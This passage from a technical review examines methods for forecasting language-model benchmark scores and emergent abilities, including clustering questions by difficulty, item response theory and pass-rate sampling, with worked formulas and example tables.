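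Ruan and colleagues did much of this for their own method. They set the cut-off at the compute of Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs, or M ≈ 1.9), which gave them 47 models to fit and 30 to test, and they reported the mean squared error on the test models. For the arithmetic tasks they lowered the cut-off to a quarter of that, because too many models below the original cut-off already had near-perfect scores. They published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas predicted the newer models' results well on the emergent tasks, including Persian-QA.

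These predictions are easier than a forecast from compute alone, though, because the model must already have been trained and tested on standard benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag. Their formula condenses those results into three measures of general ability and uses them to predict the score on the new task. A forecast from compute alone would also have to predict the three measures for a model that doesn't exist yet. This may be feasible, since the main measure rises nearly in a straight line with log compute within a single family, but the errors of the two steps would add up. Ruan and colleagues also fitted their formula to some models that scored slightly above chance, which a forecaster at an earlier stage wouldn't have.

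Wu and Lo advise using several forecasting techniques in parallel, which is more modest than the claim to predict the threshold. The advice is most useful when the techniques draw on different evidence. Slice-and-Sandwich, Hard-Lift and the sigmoid all use the same small models' answers to the same questions, so one odd model family can skew all three forecasts. Fine-tuning adds information that those answers do not contain. If the polynomials forecast a rise at twice the current compute, but the largest available model still scored at chance after fine-tuning on thousands of examples, the forecaster would have good reason to distrust the polynomials.

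## Grouping questions by their whole scaling curve

Slice-and-Sandwich sorts questions by their average score over the small models, which hides whether results improve or worsen as models get larger. Clustering-On-Difficulty (COD) instead compares questions by their results on each small model. Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, presented COD in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025). They used it to forecast a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on eight benchmarks from the results of eight smaller models.

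Wu and Lo extrapolate bends in the scaling curves, while Xu and colleagues keep only groups of questions on which accuracy rises with scale. OpenAI had earlier used a simpler grouping, sorting coding problems by difficulty to forecast GPT-4's pass rates.

### A law for questions of equal difficulty

Suppose that all the questions in a group are equally hard. COD assumes that a model's loss on the right answer falls as a power law in training compute C, towards a limit c:

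L = aC^(−b) + c

Loss is the negative logarithm of probability, so the model produces the right answer with probability e^(−L). If the question has a fixed set of options, a model that does not know the answer still guesses right a share g of the time. Expected accuracy is then

y(C) = g + (1 − g) × exp(−aC^(−b) − c)

With little compute, y stays close to the floor g. As compute grows, y climbs and levels off at g + (1 − g)e^(−c). The constant c is the loss that remains however much compute is added, for example because some questions are ambiguous or the training data lack the relevant facts. With g = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the ceiling is 84%. The exponent b sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. If b = 0.3, that loss halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The coefficient a is the size of this removable loss at one unit of compute, so its value depends on the unit.

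As long as a and b are positive, the curve never falls, so it cannot fit the humps and dips that Wu and Lo report. It also cannot exceed the highest possible score, whereas an extrapolated polynomial can.

The derivation assumes that each question has one right answer and that the model answers without reasoning first. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not hold for tests where models write out their reasoning, but they report that COD still forecasts performance on such tests reasonably well.

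### What mixed difficulty does to the average

A scaling law for loss predicts the average loss over a set of questions, but a benchmark score is the average of e^(−L), where L is the loss on each question. Applying e^(−L) to the average loss can give a very different number. For example, a model with a loss of 0.1 on one question and 3 on another answers them correctly about 90% and 5% of the time, so its mean success rate is 0.48. Its average loss is 1.55, and e^(−1.55) is only 0.21.

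A second-order expansion shows where the gap comes from. Let μ be the mean loss and σ² the variance of the losses across questions. Near μ,

e^(−L) ≈ e^(−μ) × [1 − (L − μ) + (L − μ)²/2]

Averaged over the questions, L − μ is zero and (L − μ)² is σ², which leaves

mean success ≈ e^(−μ) × (1 + σ²/2)

In the example σ² is 2.10, so the formula gives 0.44. Higher-order terms make up the remaining 0.04.

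Xu and colleagues give a different correction. Ignoring guessing, it is e^(−μ) + σ²/(2μ), which gives 0.89 for the same two questions. They start from a correct lemma, that the arithmetic mean of a set of positive numbers exceeds the geometric mean by roughly their variance divided by twice their mean. Applied to the two pass rates, the lemma gives 0.40. But their theorem uses the mean and variance of the losses instead of those of the pass rates. This makes the variance term too large by a factor of e^μ/μ, which is always at least 2.7. The error does not affect their forecasts, because the law they fit omits the variance term. Their practical conclusion also stands, since both versions of the term are zero when all the questions are equally hard.

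The gap changes as models grow, so a fixed correction would not remove it. In the invented benchmark below, both halves follow COD's law exactly, with g = 0, c = 0 and b = 0.5. The coefficient a is 0.3 for the easy half and 30 for the hard half, with compute in units of 10²¹ FLOPs. The last column shows a single curve of the same form, fitted to the averages in the first three rows.

| Log compute M | Easy half | Hard half | Average | Single curve |
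|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 39% | 0% | 19% | 19% |
| 0 | 74% | 0% | 37% | 37% |
| 1 | 91% | 0% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 97% | 5% | 51% | 49% |
| 3 | 99% | 39% | 69% | 50% |

The single curve fits the small models almost perfectly with c = 0.69, which puts its ceiling at 50%. At M = 3, its prediction is 19 points too low. The small models' average scores would look the same whether the benchmark had a real ceiling of 50% or a hard half on which scores had not yet risen.

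An average failure rate can follow a different law from the failure rates of individual problems. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied models that make k attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of failing every time is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But if the values of p are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the problems, the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1), which for large k is a power law. They prove that the exponent depends on how many problems have a p close to zero, so the hardest problems determine how the average failure rate falls.

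Some mixtures do average out to a regular curve. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study of how systems learn from realistic environments over time, derives a smooth S-shaped average from many jagged task curves if their midpoints and speeds are similar enough. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted nearly the same law as COD's to twelve whole benchmarks without clustering. They left out c, estimated g separately, and used only runs that scored at least five points above chance. For models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest one in the fit, the mean error was 2.0 points and the largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

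Sorting questions by difficulty also helps little when they are about equally hard. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports no consistent gain from modelling difficulty on some benchmarks, such as BoolQ and HellaSwag, where difficulty varies little between questions.

### From pass rates to a forecast

COD has four stages, and the first measures pass rates. Each small model answers every question 100 times. Xu and colleagues repeat this with the versions of each model saved just before and after the chosen one, to even out fluctuations in training. Each question then has a list of eight pass rates, ordered from the smallest model to the largest. (The appendix gives the length as nine, apparently by mistake.) Xu and colleagues set aside any question that no small model ever answered correctly.

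The second stage treats each list as a point in space, so that questions with similar scaling curves lie close together. With three models, pass rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 have the same average as 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, but the two points are 0.85 apart. The MeanShift algorithm centers a sphere on each point, moves it to the average position of the points inside, and repeats until the sphere stops moving. Points whose spheres stop in the same place form a cluster.

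Xu and colleagues add two rules to MeanShift. The first removes any question that is further from its cluster's centre than the sphere's radius, which is at most 0.3. The second dissolves any cluster with fewer than ten questions. The algorithm then runs again on the leftover questions until nothing changes. The two questions in the example cannot share a cluster, because no centre lies within 0.3 of both.

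Next, they fit the law to the average accuracy of each cluster and keep the cluster only if a > 1, b > 0.1 and 0 ≤ c < 1. The conditions on a and b remove clusters whose accuracy barely grows. The upper limit on c removes clusters whose accuracy would level off too low. At c = 1, the ceiling is 37% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The remaining clusters form the predictable subset. The forecast for this subset is the average of the cluster forecasts, weighted by the number of questions in each cluster.

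Finally, a smooth curve converts accuracy on the predictable subset into accuracy on the full benchmark. Xu and colleagues use a spline, a series of cubic polynomials joined end to end, which runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and passes close to the small models' pairs of scores. They also fit it to an anchor, the open model Qwen2-72B, using that model's measured scores on the subset and the full benchmark but not its training compute.

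As with Wu and Lo's difficulty score, this method uses the same results to group the questions and to fit the curves. If the 12-billion-parameter model is unusually good at certain questions, they may form a cluster whose scores rise with model size, and the fitted curve will extend a trend that comes from that one model. Collecting hundreds of answers per question reduces sampling noise but does not remove this error.

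### Forecasting a 70-billion-parameter model

The eight small models have 122 million to 12 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues trained them on the same mix of data as the target and increased the number of training tokens in proportion to the compute per token. Based on their figures, the target used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs (M ≈ 3.6), 27 times as much as the largest small model. Training all eight took about 5% as much compute as training the target, and sampling the extra answers added very little.

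The table gives the absolute errors in percentage points. The single-curve baseline fits one curve to accuracy on the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Content | Single curve | COD without anchor | COD with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 4.00 | 3.10 | 2.68 |
| MATH | Competition problems | 3.86 | 3.99 | 0.79 |
| BBH | Hard BIG-Bench tasks | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 0.68 | 2.38 | 1.97 |
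| MBPP | Short programs | 1.75 | 1.59 | 2.42 |
| AGIEval | Exams written for people | 6.00 | 4.98 | 1.64 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 4.11 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 3.72 | 1.32 | 1.39 |
| Mean | | 3.10 | 2.65 | 1.55 |
| Maximum | | 6.00 | 4.98 | 2.68 |

The single curve had the lowest mean error of the baselines. Forecasts that used training loss as an intermediate step were off by 5.29 points on average. Xu and colleagues had found that models with the same training loss can have quite different benchmark scores, and that smaller models sometimes score higher than larger ones with the same loss.

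With the anchor, COD clearly beats the single curve, but much of the gain comes from the anchor. Without it, COD's advantage in mean error is only 0.45 points, and it does worse than the single curve on three of the eight benchmarks. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the team also gave the single-curve method Qwen2-72B as an extra data point. That barely changed its mean error (3.08). The team attributes this to differences in how models with other training data and architectures improve with scale.

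The results also come from one target model, and the team had already published results for that model before settling on the final method. An earlier version of the paper used a fourth-degree polynomial instead of a spline. The polynomial's mean error was about 1.6 points with an anchor, but without one it was 3.96, which was worse than the single curve's. The spline may well be the better choice, but a new target model would test it more strongly.

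The target was not a mixture-of-experts model, and Xu and colleagues wrote in the earlier version that they had not fully explored how COD works on such models.

They also forecast the 70-billion-parameter model's scores after further training on a trillion tokens of high-quality data. They trained the small models on proportionate amounts of the same data and reused the earlier clusters. The mean error was 2.18 points. The largest was 4.76 points, on TriviaQA, where the small models' response to the new data predicted the large model's response poorly. The forecast was 79.3%, lower than the 80.7% the large model had scored before this phase, but it then scored 84.1%.

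### Which parts of the method matter

In the earlier version, Xu and colleagues removed the floor and the ceiling from the law and repeated the procedure. These are the errors on the full benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Law | BBH | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full law | 1.77 | 1.28 | 1.35 |
| No ceiling (c = 0) | 4.01 | 1.56 | 3.88 |
| No floor (g = 0) | 11.20 | 3.55 | 4.37 |
| Neither | 8.88 | 3.35 | 4.27 |

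The floor makes the largest difference on BBH. A law without a floor has to start from zero, so it fits poorly on tasks where small models get some answers right by guessing. On MMLU-Pro, leaving out either part roughly triples the error.

They also compared clustering algorithms on four benchmarks. K-means, which needs the number of clusters in advance, had a mean error of 3.76 points and a maximum of 8.99. Ordinary MeanShift reduced these to 1.68 and 3.08. The two rules added in the modified version barely changed the mean error, which was 1.66, but lowered the maximum to 2.23.

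In the later version, dropping all the conditions on a, b and c raised the mean error from 1.55 to 2.61 points. More than half of the increase came from BBH, where the error rose from 0.47 to 5.33. Results on many BBH questions go up and down without improving much, and in the earlier tests about a third of the questions fitted no cluster. On MATH, MBPP and MMLU-Pro, the forecasts were slightly better without the conditions. Relaxing the condition on a or b alone made almost no difference, while lowering the limit on c from 1 to 0.5 raised the mean error to 2.21.

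Xu and colleagues list the number of settings as a limitation. A forecaster has to choose the minimum cluster size, the rule for the radius and how closely the spline follows the data. The default values worked on their eight benchmarks, but a forecaster cannot check whether they work on a new benchmark until the large model exists. The method also needs enough questions to fill the clusters, which rules out small, specialised tests.

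### Questions that no small model can answer

The questions that models still answer no better than chance matter most for forecasting emergence, but COD does not extrapolate their pass rates. Xu and colleagues write that they cannot estimate when models will begin to solve questions that no small model ever got right. Guessing keeps the pass rate above zero on multiple-choice questions, but a cluster with a flat pass rate should still fail the condition on a or b and be excluded. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes the same obstacle for whole benchmarks, where scores near zero give no trend to extrapolate.

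More samples would recover some of these questions. A model that solves a question once in a thousand attempts has a 74% chance of failing 300 times in a row. COD then treats the question like one the model could never solve.

The excluded questions still count towards the full score, so the spline has to account for them. Suppose 80% of a benchmark's questions are predictable and no small model can solve any of the others. Every small model's full score is then 0.8 times its subset score. With a forecast of 90% on the subset, the large model's full score would be 72% if it solved none of the other questions and 82% if it solved half of them. The small models' results are compatible with both. The spline must bend upwards somewhere to reach (1, 1), but those results don't show where.

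MATH resembles this example. About 81% of its questions were in the predictable subset, which left out many of the hard questions with scores near zero. Adding the anchor cut the error from 3.99 points to 0.79. On MMLU-Pro, where about 94% of the questions were predictable, the anchor made almost no difference.

Qwen2-72B was a convenient anchor because it was about as capable as the target on some tests. On GSM8K, for example, it scored 88.63% and the target scored 88.55%. Its results therefore show how a model at that level does on questions that the small models cannot answer. A developer training the first model with a new ability would have no such anchor.

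COD is better suited to forecasting how far an ability will develop once small models begin to show it than to locating T when none of them has it. Its 27-fold reach in compute is therefore not comparable with the 4.3-fold lead that Snell and colleagues reported on MMLU using only models near chance. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that COD is not accurate enough for a target model of about 10 billion parameters when the largest of the small models has about 2 billion, because too many questions are then at or near the floor. They consider methods that extrapolate each question separately more reliable in that case.

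COD should be less prone to false alarms than Slice-and-Sandwich, whose polynomials tend to predict a rise on any benchmark. If every cluster is flat, none should pass COD's filters, and the forecaster gets no forecast. But the filters may also reject a cluster that is about to improve sharply if its accuracy has fallen and then recovered, as it did on Wu and Lo's hard slices. Wu and Lo found that pattern on multiple-choice tasks scored by comparing the probabilities of the options, a format on which Xu and colleagues did not test COD.

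## Using easy questions to predict results on hard ones

COD fits a separate curve to each cluster, so a model's results on easy clusters don't affect the forecast for hard ones. Item response theory links the two by assuming that a single ability determines a model's results on every question. If that holds, a forecaster can measure a small model's ability on questions it sometimes gets right, then predict how larger models will do on questions the small model almost always gets wrong.

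### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Psychologists developed the theory for tests taken by people. Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) compares its use on language models to the scoring of the SAT. Each test-taker has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty z and a discrimination d. The probability of a right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

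When a test-taker's ability equals a question's difficulty, the probability p of a correct answer is 50%. The question's discrimination d sets how steeply p rises with ability around that point. The simplest version of the theory gives every question the same d, while the two-parameter version estimates d for each question. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used the two-parameter version on six benchmarks and found that many questions with low discrimination had the wrong answer marked as right. Neither version accounts for guessing, so p approaches zero for a very weak model, even on four-option questions where random guessing would give 25%.

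The forecaster first calibrates the questions by collecting answers from many models and estimating z and d for every question. For a new model, the forecaster keeps those values fixed and estimates only θ. The Fisher information, d²p(1 − p), is a standard measure of how much one answer reveals about θ. It is greatest when the model is equally likely to succeed or fail and close to zero when the model is almost sure to fail, so answers to easy questions provide most of the information about small models' abilities.

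### From compute to a benchmark score

In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues report that when models of different sizes train on the same mix of text, ability rises in a straight line with log compute:

θ = αM + β

The benchmark score is the average of p over all the questions. The constants α and β belong to the training mix, and z and d belong to the questions. A model has even odds on a question when

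M = (z − β) / α

For example, let α = 2, β = −3 and d = 2. A model has a 50% chance of answering an easy question with z = −1 correctly at M = 1, or 10²² FLOPs, and a hard question with z = 3 at M = 3, or 10²⁴ FLOPs. At M = 1, its chance on the hard question is about 0.03%, so its answer to the easy question gives roughly 750 times as much information about its ability as its answer to the hard one.

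The last two columns of the table show two invented benchmarks. In the narrow one, every question has a difficulty of 1. The wide one has five equally sized groups of questions, with difficulties of −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5.

| Log compute M | Easy question | Hard question | Narrow benchmark | Wide benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 88% | 0% | 12% | 40% |
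| 2 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 12% | 88% | 60% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 98% | 70% |
| 4 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 90% |

Both benchmarks reach 50% at the same compute, and ability grows at the same steady rate in both cases. But between M = 1.5 and M = 2.5, the narrow benchmark gains 76 points and the wide one gains 20. The Stanford AIMS Lab notes more generally that the spread of difficulties determines how the total score scales.

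This account of emergence attributes a benchmark's jump to questions that are about equally hard and discriminate sharply between weaker and stronger models. Unlike Wu and Lo's account, it doesn't require accuracy to fall first on any group of questions. The benchmarks that jump most abruptly therefore give the method the least useful data, because they contain no easy questions on which to measure a small model's ability. The forecaster has to find easy questions in another test of the same ability.

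### Using probabilities instead of right and wrong

Calibration normally uses right-or-wrong answers. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it minimises the sum of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A wrong answer counts the same whether the model gave the right option a probability of 0.01 or 0.20. Truong and colleagues keep that difference by fitting P, the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. They assume P follows a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1, with the predicted p as its mean. A precision parameter φ sets how tightly P clusters around the mean, so that P has variance p(1 − p)/(1 + φ). The Beta loss is the negative log of this distribution's density at the observed P. For instance, with p = 0.3 and φ = 20, the standard deviation is 0.10, so an observed P of 0.5 is two standard deviations from the mean and adds much more to the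 loss than 0.35 does.

In a simulation with 100 questions and equal discriminations, the Beta loss recovered the difficulties almost perfectly from two test-takers, while recovering them from right-or-wrong answers took at least 64. The simulated data followed the theory exactly except for noise of 0.01 in each probability, so the advantage will probably be smaller with real models. The results were much less precise when discriminations varied. The typical error in the question parameters was below 0.7, which is large when the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.

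The choice of data affects forecasting as well as cost. An earlier version of *Item Response Scaling Laws* estimated ability from right-or-wrong answers as several models trained. The estimates fluctuated less than accuracy on a random subset of questions, but they showed the same sudden jumps and were just as hard to predict. Converting accuracy to ability therefore doesn't produce a trend if accuracy has none. The smooth curves came from the probability of the right answer, which was already smooth without item response theory.

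### Predicting the hard half

The main test uses the DataDecide models, which have 4 million to 1 billion parameters and which Magnusson and colleagues trained to compare text collections. Including the versions saved during training, there were 6,612 checkpoints, all with results on 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Truong and colleagues calibrated the questions on models from five randomly chosen collections and kept models from the other 20 for testing.

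They then split each benchmark into easy and hard questions by the average probability that all the checkpoints gave to the right answer. They estimated each test checkpoint's ability from the easy questions alone, then used it with the calibrated difficulties and discriminations of the hard questions to predict results on them. The predicted curves closely followed the measured ones, for example on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They also predicted results on ARC Challenge from ability on ARC Easy, which tests the same kind of reasoning at a lower level.

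Abilities estimated separately on the two ARC sets had a correlation of 0.99. But the models' compute varies by a factor of nearly 80,000, and any two scores that improve steadily over such a range will correlate strongly. A correlation among models of the same size would better test whether the sets measure the same thing. For two years of the AIME mathematics competition, the correlation was 0.80, though with only 12 models.

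The earlier version contains a test with more independent calibration, in which the question difficulties came from 42 to 91 varied models on a public leaderboard. Using 154 checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the researchers estimated ability on the easier questions of WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge. They fitted a smooth curve of ability against compute and used it to predict accuracy on the harder questions. The predictions closely matched the actual results. Across 13 models and 13 benchmarks, this approach consistently had lower error than a conventional scaling law. But the conventional law was fitted to the easy questions and then applied unchanged to the hard ones, as if they were equally difficult. A fairer baseline would use the calibration models to estimate how scores on the easy part relate to scores on the hard part, without item response theory.

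None of these tests predicts a jump before it happens. The easy-to-hard predictions use each checkpoint's own answers to the easy questions, so they only predict how that same checkpoint will do on harder ones. Forecasting a larger model's results also requires extending the line that relates ability to log compute.

In another experiment, Truong and colleagues extended the line from smaller models to predict which text collections would produce the best billion-parameter models. On ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and MMLU, the version with the Beta loss did about as well as a conventional law fitted to probabilities, and it did better on four other benchmarks. The experiment tests whether the predictions rank the collections correctly, which they can do even if every predicted score is too high.

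The method needed only 50 questions per benchmark for each new checkpoint. Stanford HAI says this cuts computational demands by as much as 99%, but the reduction is in the number of questions asked. Developers still have to train the small models, and someone has to calibrate the questions. Calibration in this experiment required complete results for about a fifth of the collections' models, or roughly 50 million answers.

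### Three benchmarks where it failed

The method found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag or WinoGrande (a test of which noun a pronoun refers to). Truong and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks, whose questions they found too similar. The standard deviations of question difficulty and discrimination were 0.19 and 0.14 on BoolQ and 0.29 and 0.30 on HellaSwag, compared with 0.55 and 0.61 on ARC Challenge. The researchers also found that the average question on BoolQ and HellaSwag carried little information at any level of ability.

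Similarity among the questions cannot by itself explain low information at every ability level. A hundred identical questions with high discrimination would give a great deal of information about models whose ability is near the questions' difficulty, since each question contributes d²/4 when a model has even odds of answering it correctly, where d is the question's discrimination. The information can be low at every level only if the questions discriminate weakly. This is plausible for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because Magnusson and colleagues report that it was the only one of the ten benchmarks on which their models' performance was trivial.

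HellaSwag is harder to explain this way. Truong and colleagues call it extremely noisy, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports, from 375 models and 30 benchmarks, that scaling-law errors are smaller on benchmarks with less noise. But HellaSwag scores varied little between training runs when Magnusson and colleagues scored the same DataDecide models by the raw probability of the right answer. Scores from small models, using 0.01% of the target model's compute, ranked the text collections correctly in over 80% of comparisons.

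Hofmann and colleagues also found that HellaSwag's questions vary in difficulty. They calibrated the questions on right-or-wrong answers from 102 models, then used the results to choose suitable questions at each stage of training. As a 7-billion-parameter model improved, the chosen questions went from very easy to much harder. For another model of the same size, estimated ability kept rising near the end of training, after accuracy on random questions had levelled off. HellaSwag's questions may therefore seem uniform in difficulty because of the small models or the type of score used for calibration. A forecaster who sees the method fail on a benchmark should try another calibration before concluding that the questions are the cause.

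### Questions without a known difficulty

Predicting results on a hard question requires knowing its difficulty and discrimination, which are estimated from models that have already attempted it. In the DataDecide tests, Truong and colleagues divided the models by text collection rather than size, so the calibration included models as large as the target. The questions were hard for the smaller checkpoints, but the researchers already had results on them from billion-parameter models. They acknowledge that the method works only on established benchmarks and recommend it to complement conventional scaling laws.

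When answers are scored only as right or wrong, all the questions that no calibration model has solved effectively get the same maximum difficulty, as Hofmann and colleagues point out. The next model might solve one of these questions while another needs a thousand times more compute, but the calibration cannot distinguish them. Hofmann and colleagues recommend recalibrating regularly as better models appear. This keeps the scale useful for comparing models, but it comes too late to forecast when a question will first become solvable.

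Measuring the probability that a model gives the right answer relaxes the limit a little, because this probability can rise slightly long before the model chooses that answer. Suppose that it rises from 0.010 to 0.030 when compute grows tenfold. A logistic curve through the two points reaches 0.5 after another 3.1 tenfold increases. However, the forecast can be sensitive to small changes in either measurement. If the second value were 0.025, the curve would reach 0.5 after 3.9 tenfold increases, which is almost seven times as much compute.

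Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly correlate weakly with how hard questions are for models, so they are usually a poor substitute for difficulties estimated from models' results. Difficulties estimated in a different test setup can also be unreliable. The earlier version of *Item Response Scaling Laws* compared difficulties from a public leaderboard with ones from repeated sampling, and the two sets agreed well on three of six benchmarks and poorly on the others.

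*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the idea to whole benchmarks, using their overall scores when results for individual questions are missing. This allows the use of more benchmarks with a wider range of difficulty, which helps when one benchmark has too few easy questions. It does not help with a new benchmark on which every model scores zero, because those scores show only that the benchmark is too hard for those models.

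### Rising curves and U-shaped slices

Item response theory appears to contradict Wu and Lo's U-shaped slices. If every discrimination is positive, as Hofmann and colleagues require, p rises with ability on every question, so a change in ability should move scores on all questions in the same direction. But Wu and Lo report that just below the threshold, scores on hard questions rise while scores on easy ones fall. Allowing negative discriminations would not explain the U shape, because the curve for such a question would only fall as ability rises.

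Both results can be correct because the teams measured different things. Truong and colleagues used the raw probability of the right answer, adjusted for the answer's length, while Wu and Lo divided that probability by the total probability of all the listed options. On the arithmetic and Persian tasks, Wu and Lo's declines disappeared when they used raw probability. The teams also agree on ARC and HellaSwag, where Wu and Lo found no opposing shapes and most slices improved steadily.

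The disagreement is hardest to explain for MMLU, which both teams tested. Magnusson and colleagues scored the text of each answer, so a preference for a particular letter could have distorted Wu and Lo's curves but not the DataDecide results. The models also differ in compute. The DataDecide models range from M ≈ −5 to M ≈ −0.15, far below the MMLU threshold of 1.5. But that range includes the two smallest Pythia models in Wu and Lo's examples, at −0.90 and −0.54, where scores were rising on easy questions and falling on hard ones. The difference in compute therefore cannot fully explain the disagreement.

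The good fit in the DataDecide tests is also weaker evidence against dips than it may seem. Truong and colleagues report that predicted and observed probabilities correlate strongly across questions and checkpoints. Much of that correlation could arise because some answers are more probable than others for every model, and the fitted difficulties capture this even if individual curves dip. A question on which scores fall and then recover would also tend to get a low discrimination, so the procedure that picks 50 informative questions would usually avoid it, since information depends on d².

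Assuming that models have more than one ability could reconcile the findings. A score can dip when a question needs two skills that grow at different rates, as on NeQA's negated questions. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results from statistical models with several abilities than from those with one ability per benchmark, but they were trying to measure language models efficiently and were not looking for dips.

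Running the easy-to-hard test on Wu and Lo's conditioned scores could settle much of this. Scores on easy questions fall between their peak and the threshold, so the estimated ability would fall too, and the method would predict worse results on hard questions. Wu and Lo's data show those results improving. If researchers shuffled the answer options and ranked the questions with separate models, and the prediction still went in the wrong direction, a single ability would not be enough to describe how models improve below the threshold.

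## Forecasting pass rates on written answers

When a model has to write a program or a worked solution, guessing almost never succeeds, so even a rare correct answer is evidence of some ability. Several forecasting methods therefore sample many answers to each question, count how many pass, and extrapolate the pass rate.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

An early and influential forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It concerns HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which a model writes a short Python function that must pass several automatic tests. OpenAI fitted the law

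−E[log pass rate] = αC^(−k)

where E is the average over a group of problems, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose the left-hand side is 2 for a small model and k is 0.1. A thousand times more compute then halves it to 1, which raises the typical (geometric mean) pass rate from 14% to 37%.

The models in the fit used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six difficulty buckets of about 25 problems each, based on the smaller models' results. It registered its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began. The report shows the result for the third-easiest bucket, where the forecast was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the other forecasts were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

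OpenAI does not explain this miss. It may have occurred because the law has no ceiling and so predicts that failures will eventually disappear. A few ambiguous problems or faulty tests would prevent that, and they would matter most in a bucket where models rarely fail for other reasons.

A thousandfold extrapolation is far beyond COD's 27-fold, but small models could already sometimes solve these problems. OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model in it solved at least once, because it could not estimate lower pass rates. It hypothesised that the law also holds for the remaining problems. The report doesn't disclose GPT-4's compute or the size of the forecast errors, so outsiders cannot check how impressive the result is. OpenAI also forecast the mean logarithm of the pass rate, not the benchmark score, which was 67.0% for GPT-4.

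OpenAI adds that performance on an individual problem may occasionally worsen with scale. A smooth curve for a bucket of 25 problems therefore does not guarantee steady improvement on any one of them.

### Why the hardest questions dominate a mean of logarithms

On a hypothetical ten-question benchmark, a model has a 90% pass rate on nine questions and a 0.01% pass rate on the tenth.

| Case | Mean pass rate | Mean log pass rate |
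|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 81% | −1.02 |
| The nine easy questions rise to 100% | 90% | −0.92 |
| The hard question rises to 0.1% | 81% | −0.79 |

A tenfold gain in the pass rate on the hard question raises the mean logarithm more than raising the pass rates on the nine easy questions to 100%, although no user would notice the tenfold gain. This is because a logarithm measures proportional change, and only a very low pass rate can rise by a large factor.

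This sensitivity helps with forecasting because it can reveal progress that the ordinary score doesn't show, but it also magnifies noise. The model should solve the hard question about once in 10,000 attempts. If it succeeds three times by chance, the mean logarithm rises by 0.11, more than it would if the model mastered all the easy questions. If it never succeeds, the logarithm is minus infinity and the average is meaningless.

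OpenAI reduces the problem by grouping questions with similar pass rates into buckets, so that no single question dominates. Leaving out the hardest questions removes the infinities, but a new ability would show up last on those questions.

### Sampling until a success

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the very low pass rates directly in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their procedure, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until *r* of them pass, with *r* usually 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. Easy questions need few attempts, so most of the sampling goes to the hard ones. To keep the sampling finite, they stopped after 10,000 attempts on HumanEval and 100,000 on other tasks.

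The table shows what to expect when *r* is 1. The last column is the average of 1/K over many repetitions without a cap.

| True pass rate | Average attempts needed | Chance of no success in 10,000 | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0% | 69% |
| 1% | 100 | 0% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.69% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 37% | 0.092% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 90% | 0.012% |

Sampling takes little compute relative to training, except for the smallest models. If each answer is 300 tokens long and all 164 HumanEval problems reach the cap of 10,000 answers, the model generates 492 million tokens. Generating a token takes about a third of the compute of training on one, so sampling would add 0.5% to the training compute of Hu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, which trained on 30.8 billion tokens. It would add 23% for their smallest model, which trained on 720 million tokens.

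Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the pass rate that makes the observed number of attempts most probable. But the last column shows that this estimate is too high on average, because a lucky early success makes it very large. The bias grows as the true rate falls, which would make small models look better than they are and flatten the trend. Waiting for two successes and using 1/(K − 1) would remove the bias.

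The bias may not have affected all of the results. Hu and colleagues report the pass rates of six models on two HumanEval problems, and every rate is a multiple of 1/1,600. This suggests that they made a fixed 1,600 attempts per problem, which gives an unbiased estimate.

| Model (parameters) | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 billion | 0.4% | 0% |
| 0.1 billion | 5.1% | 0% |
| 0.2 billion | 35.1% | 0% |
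| 0.5 billion | 36.3% | 0.06% |
| 0.9 billion | 56.8% | 0.19% |
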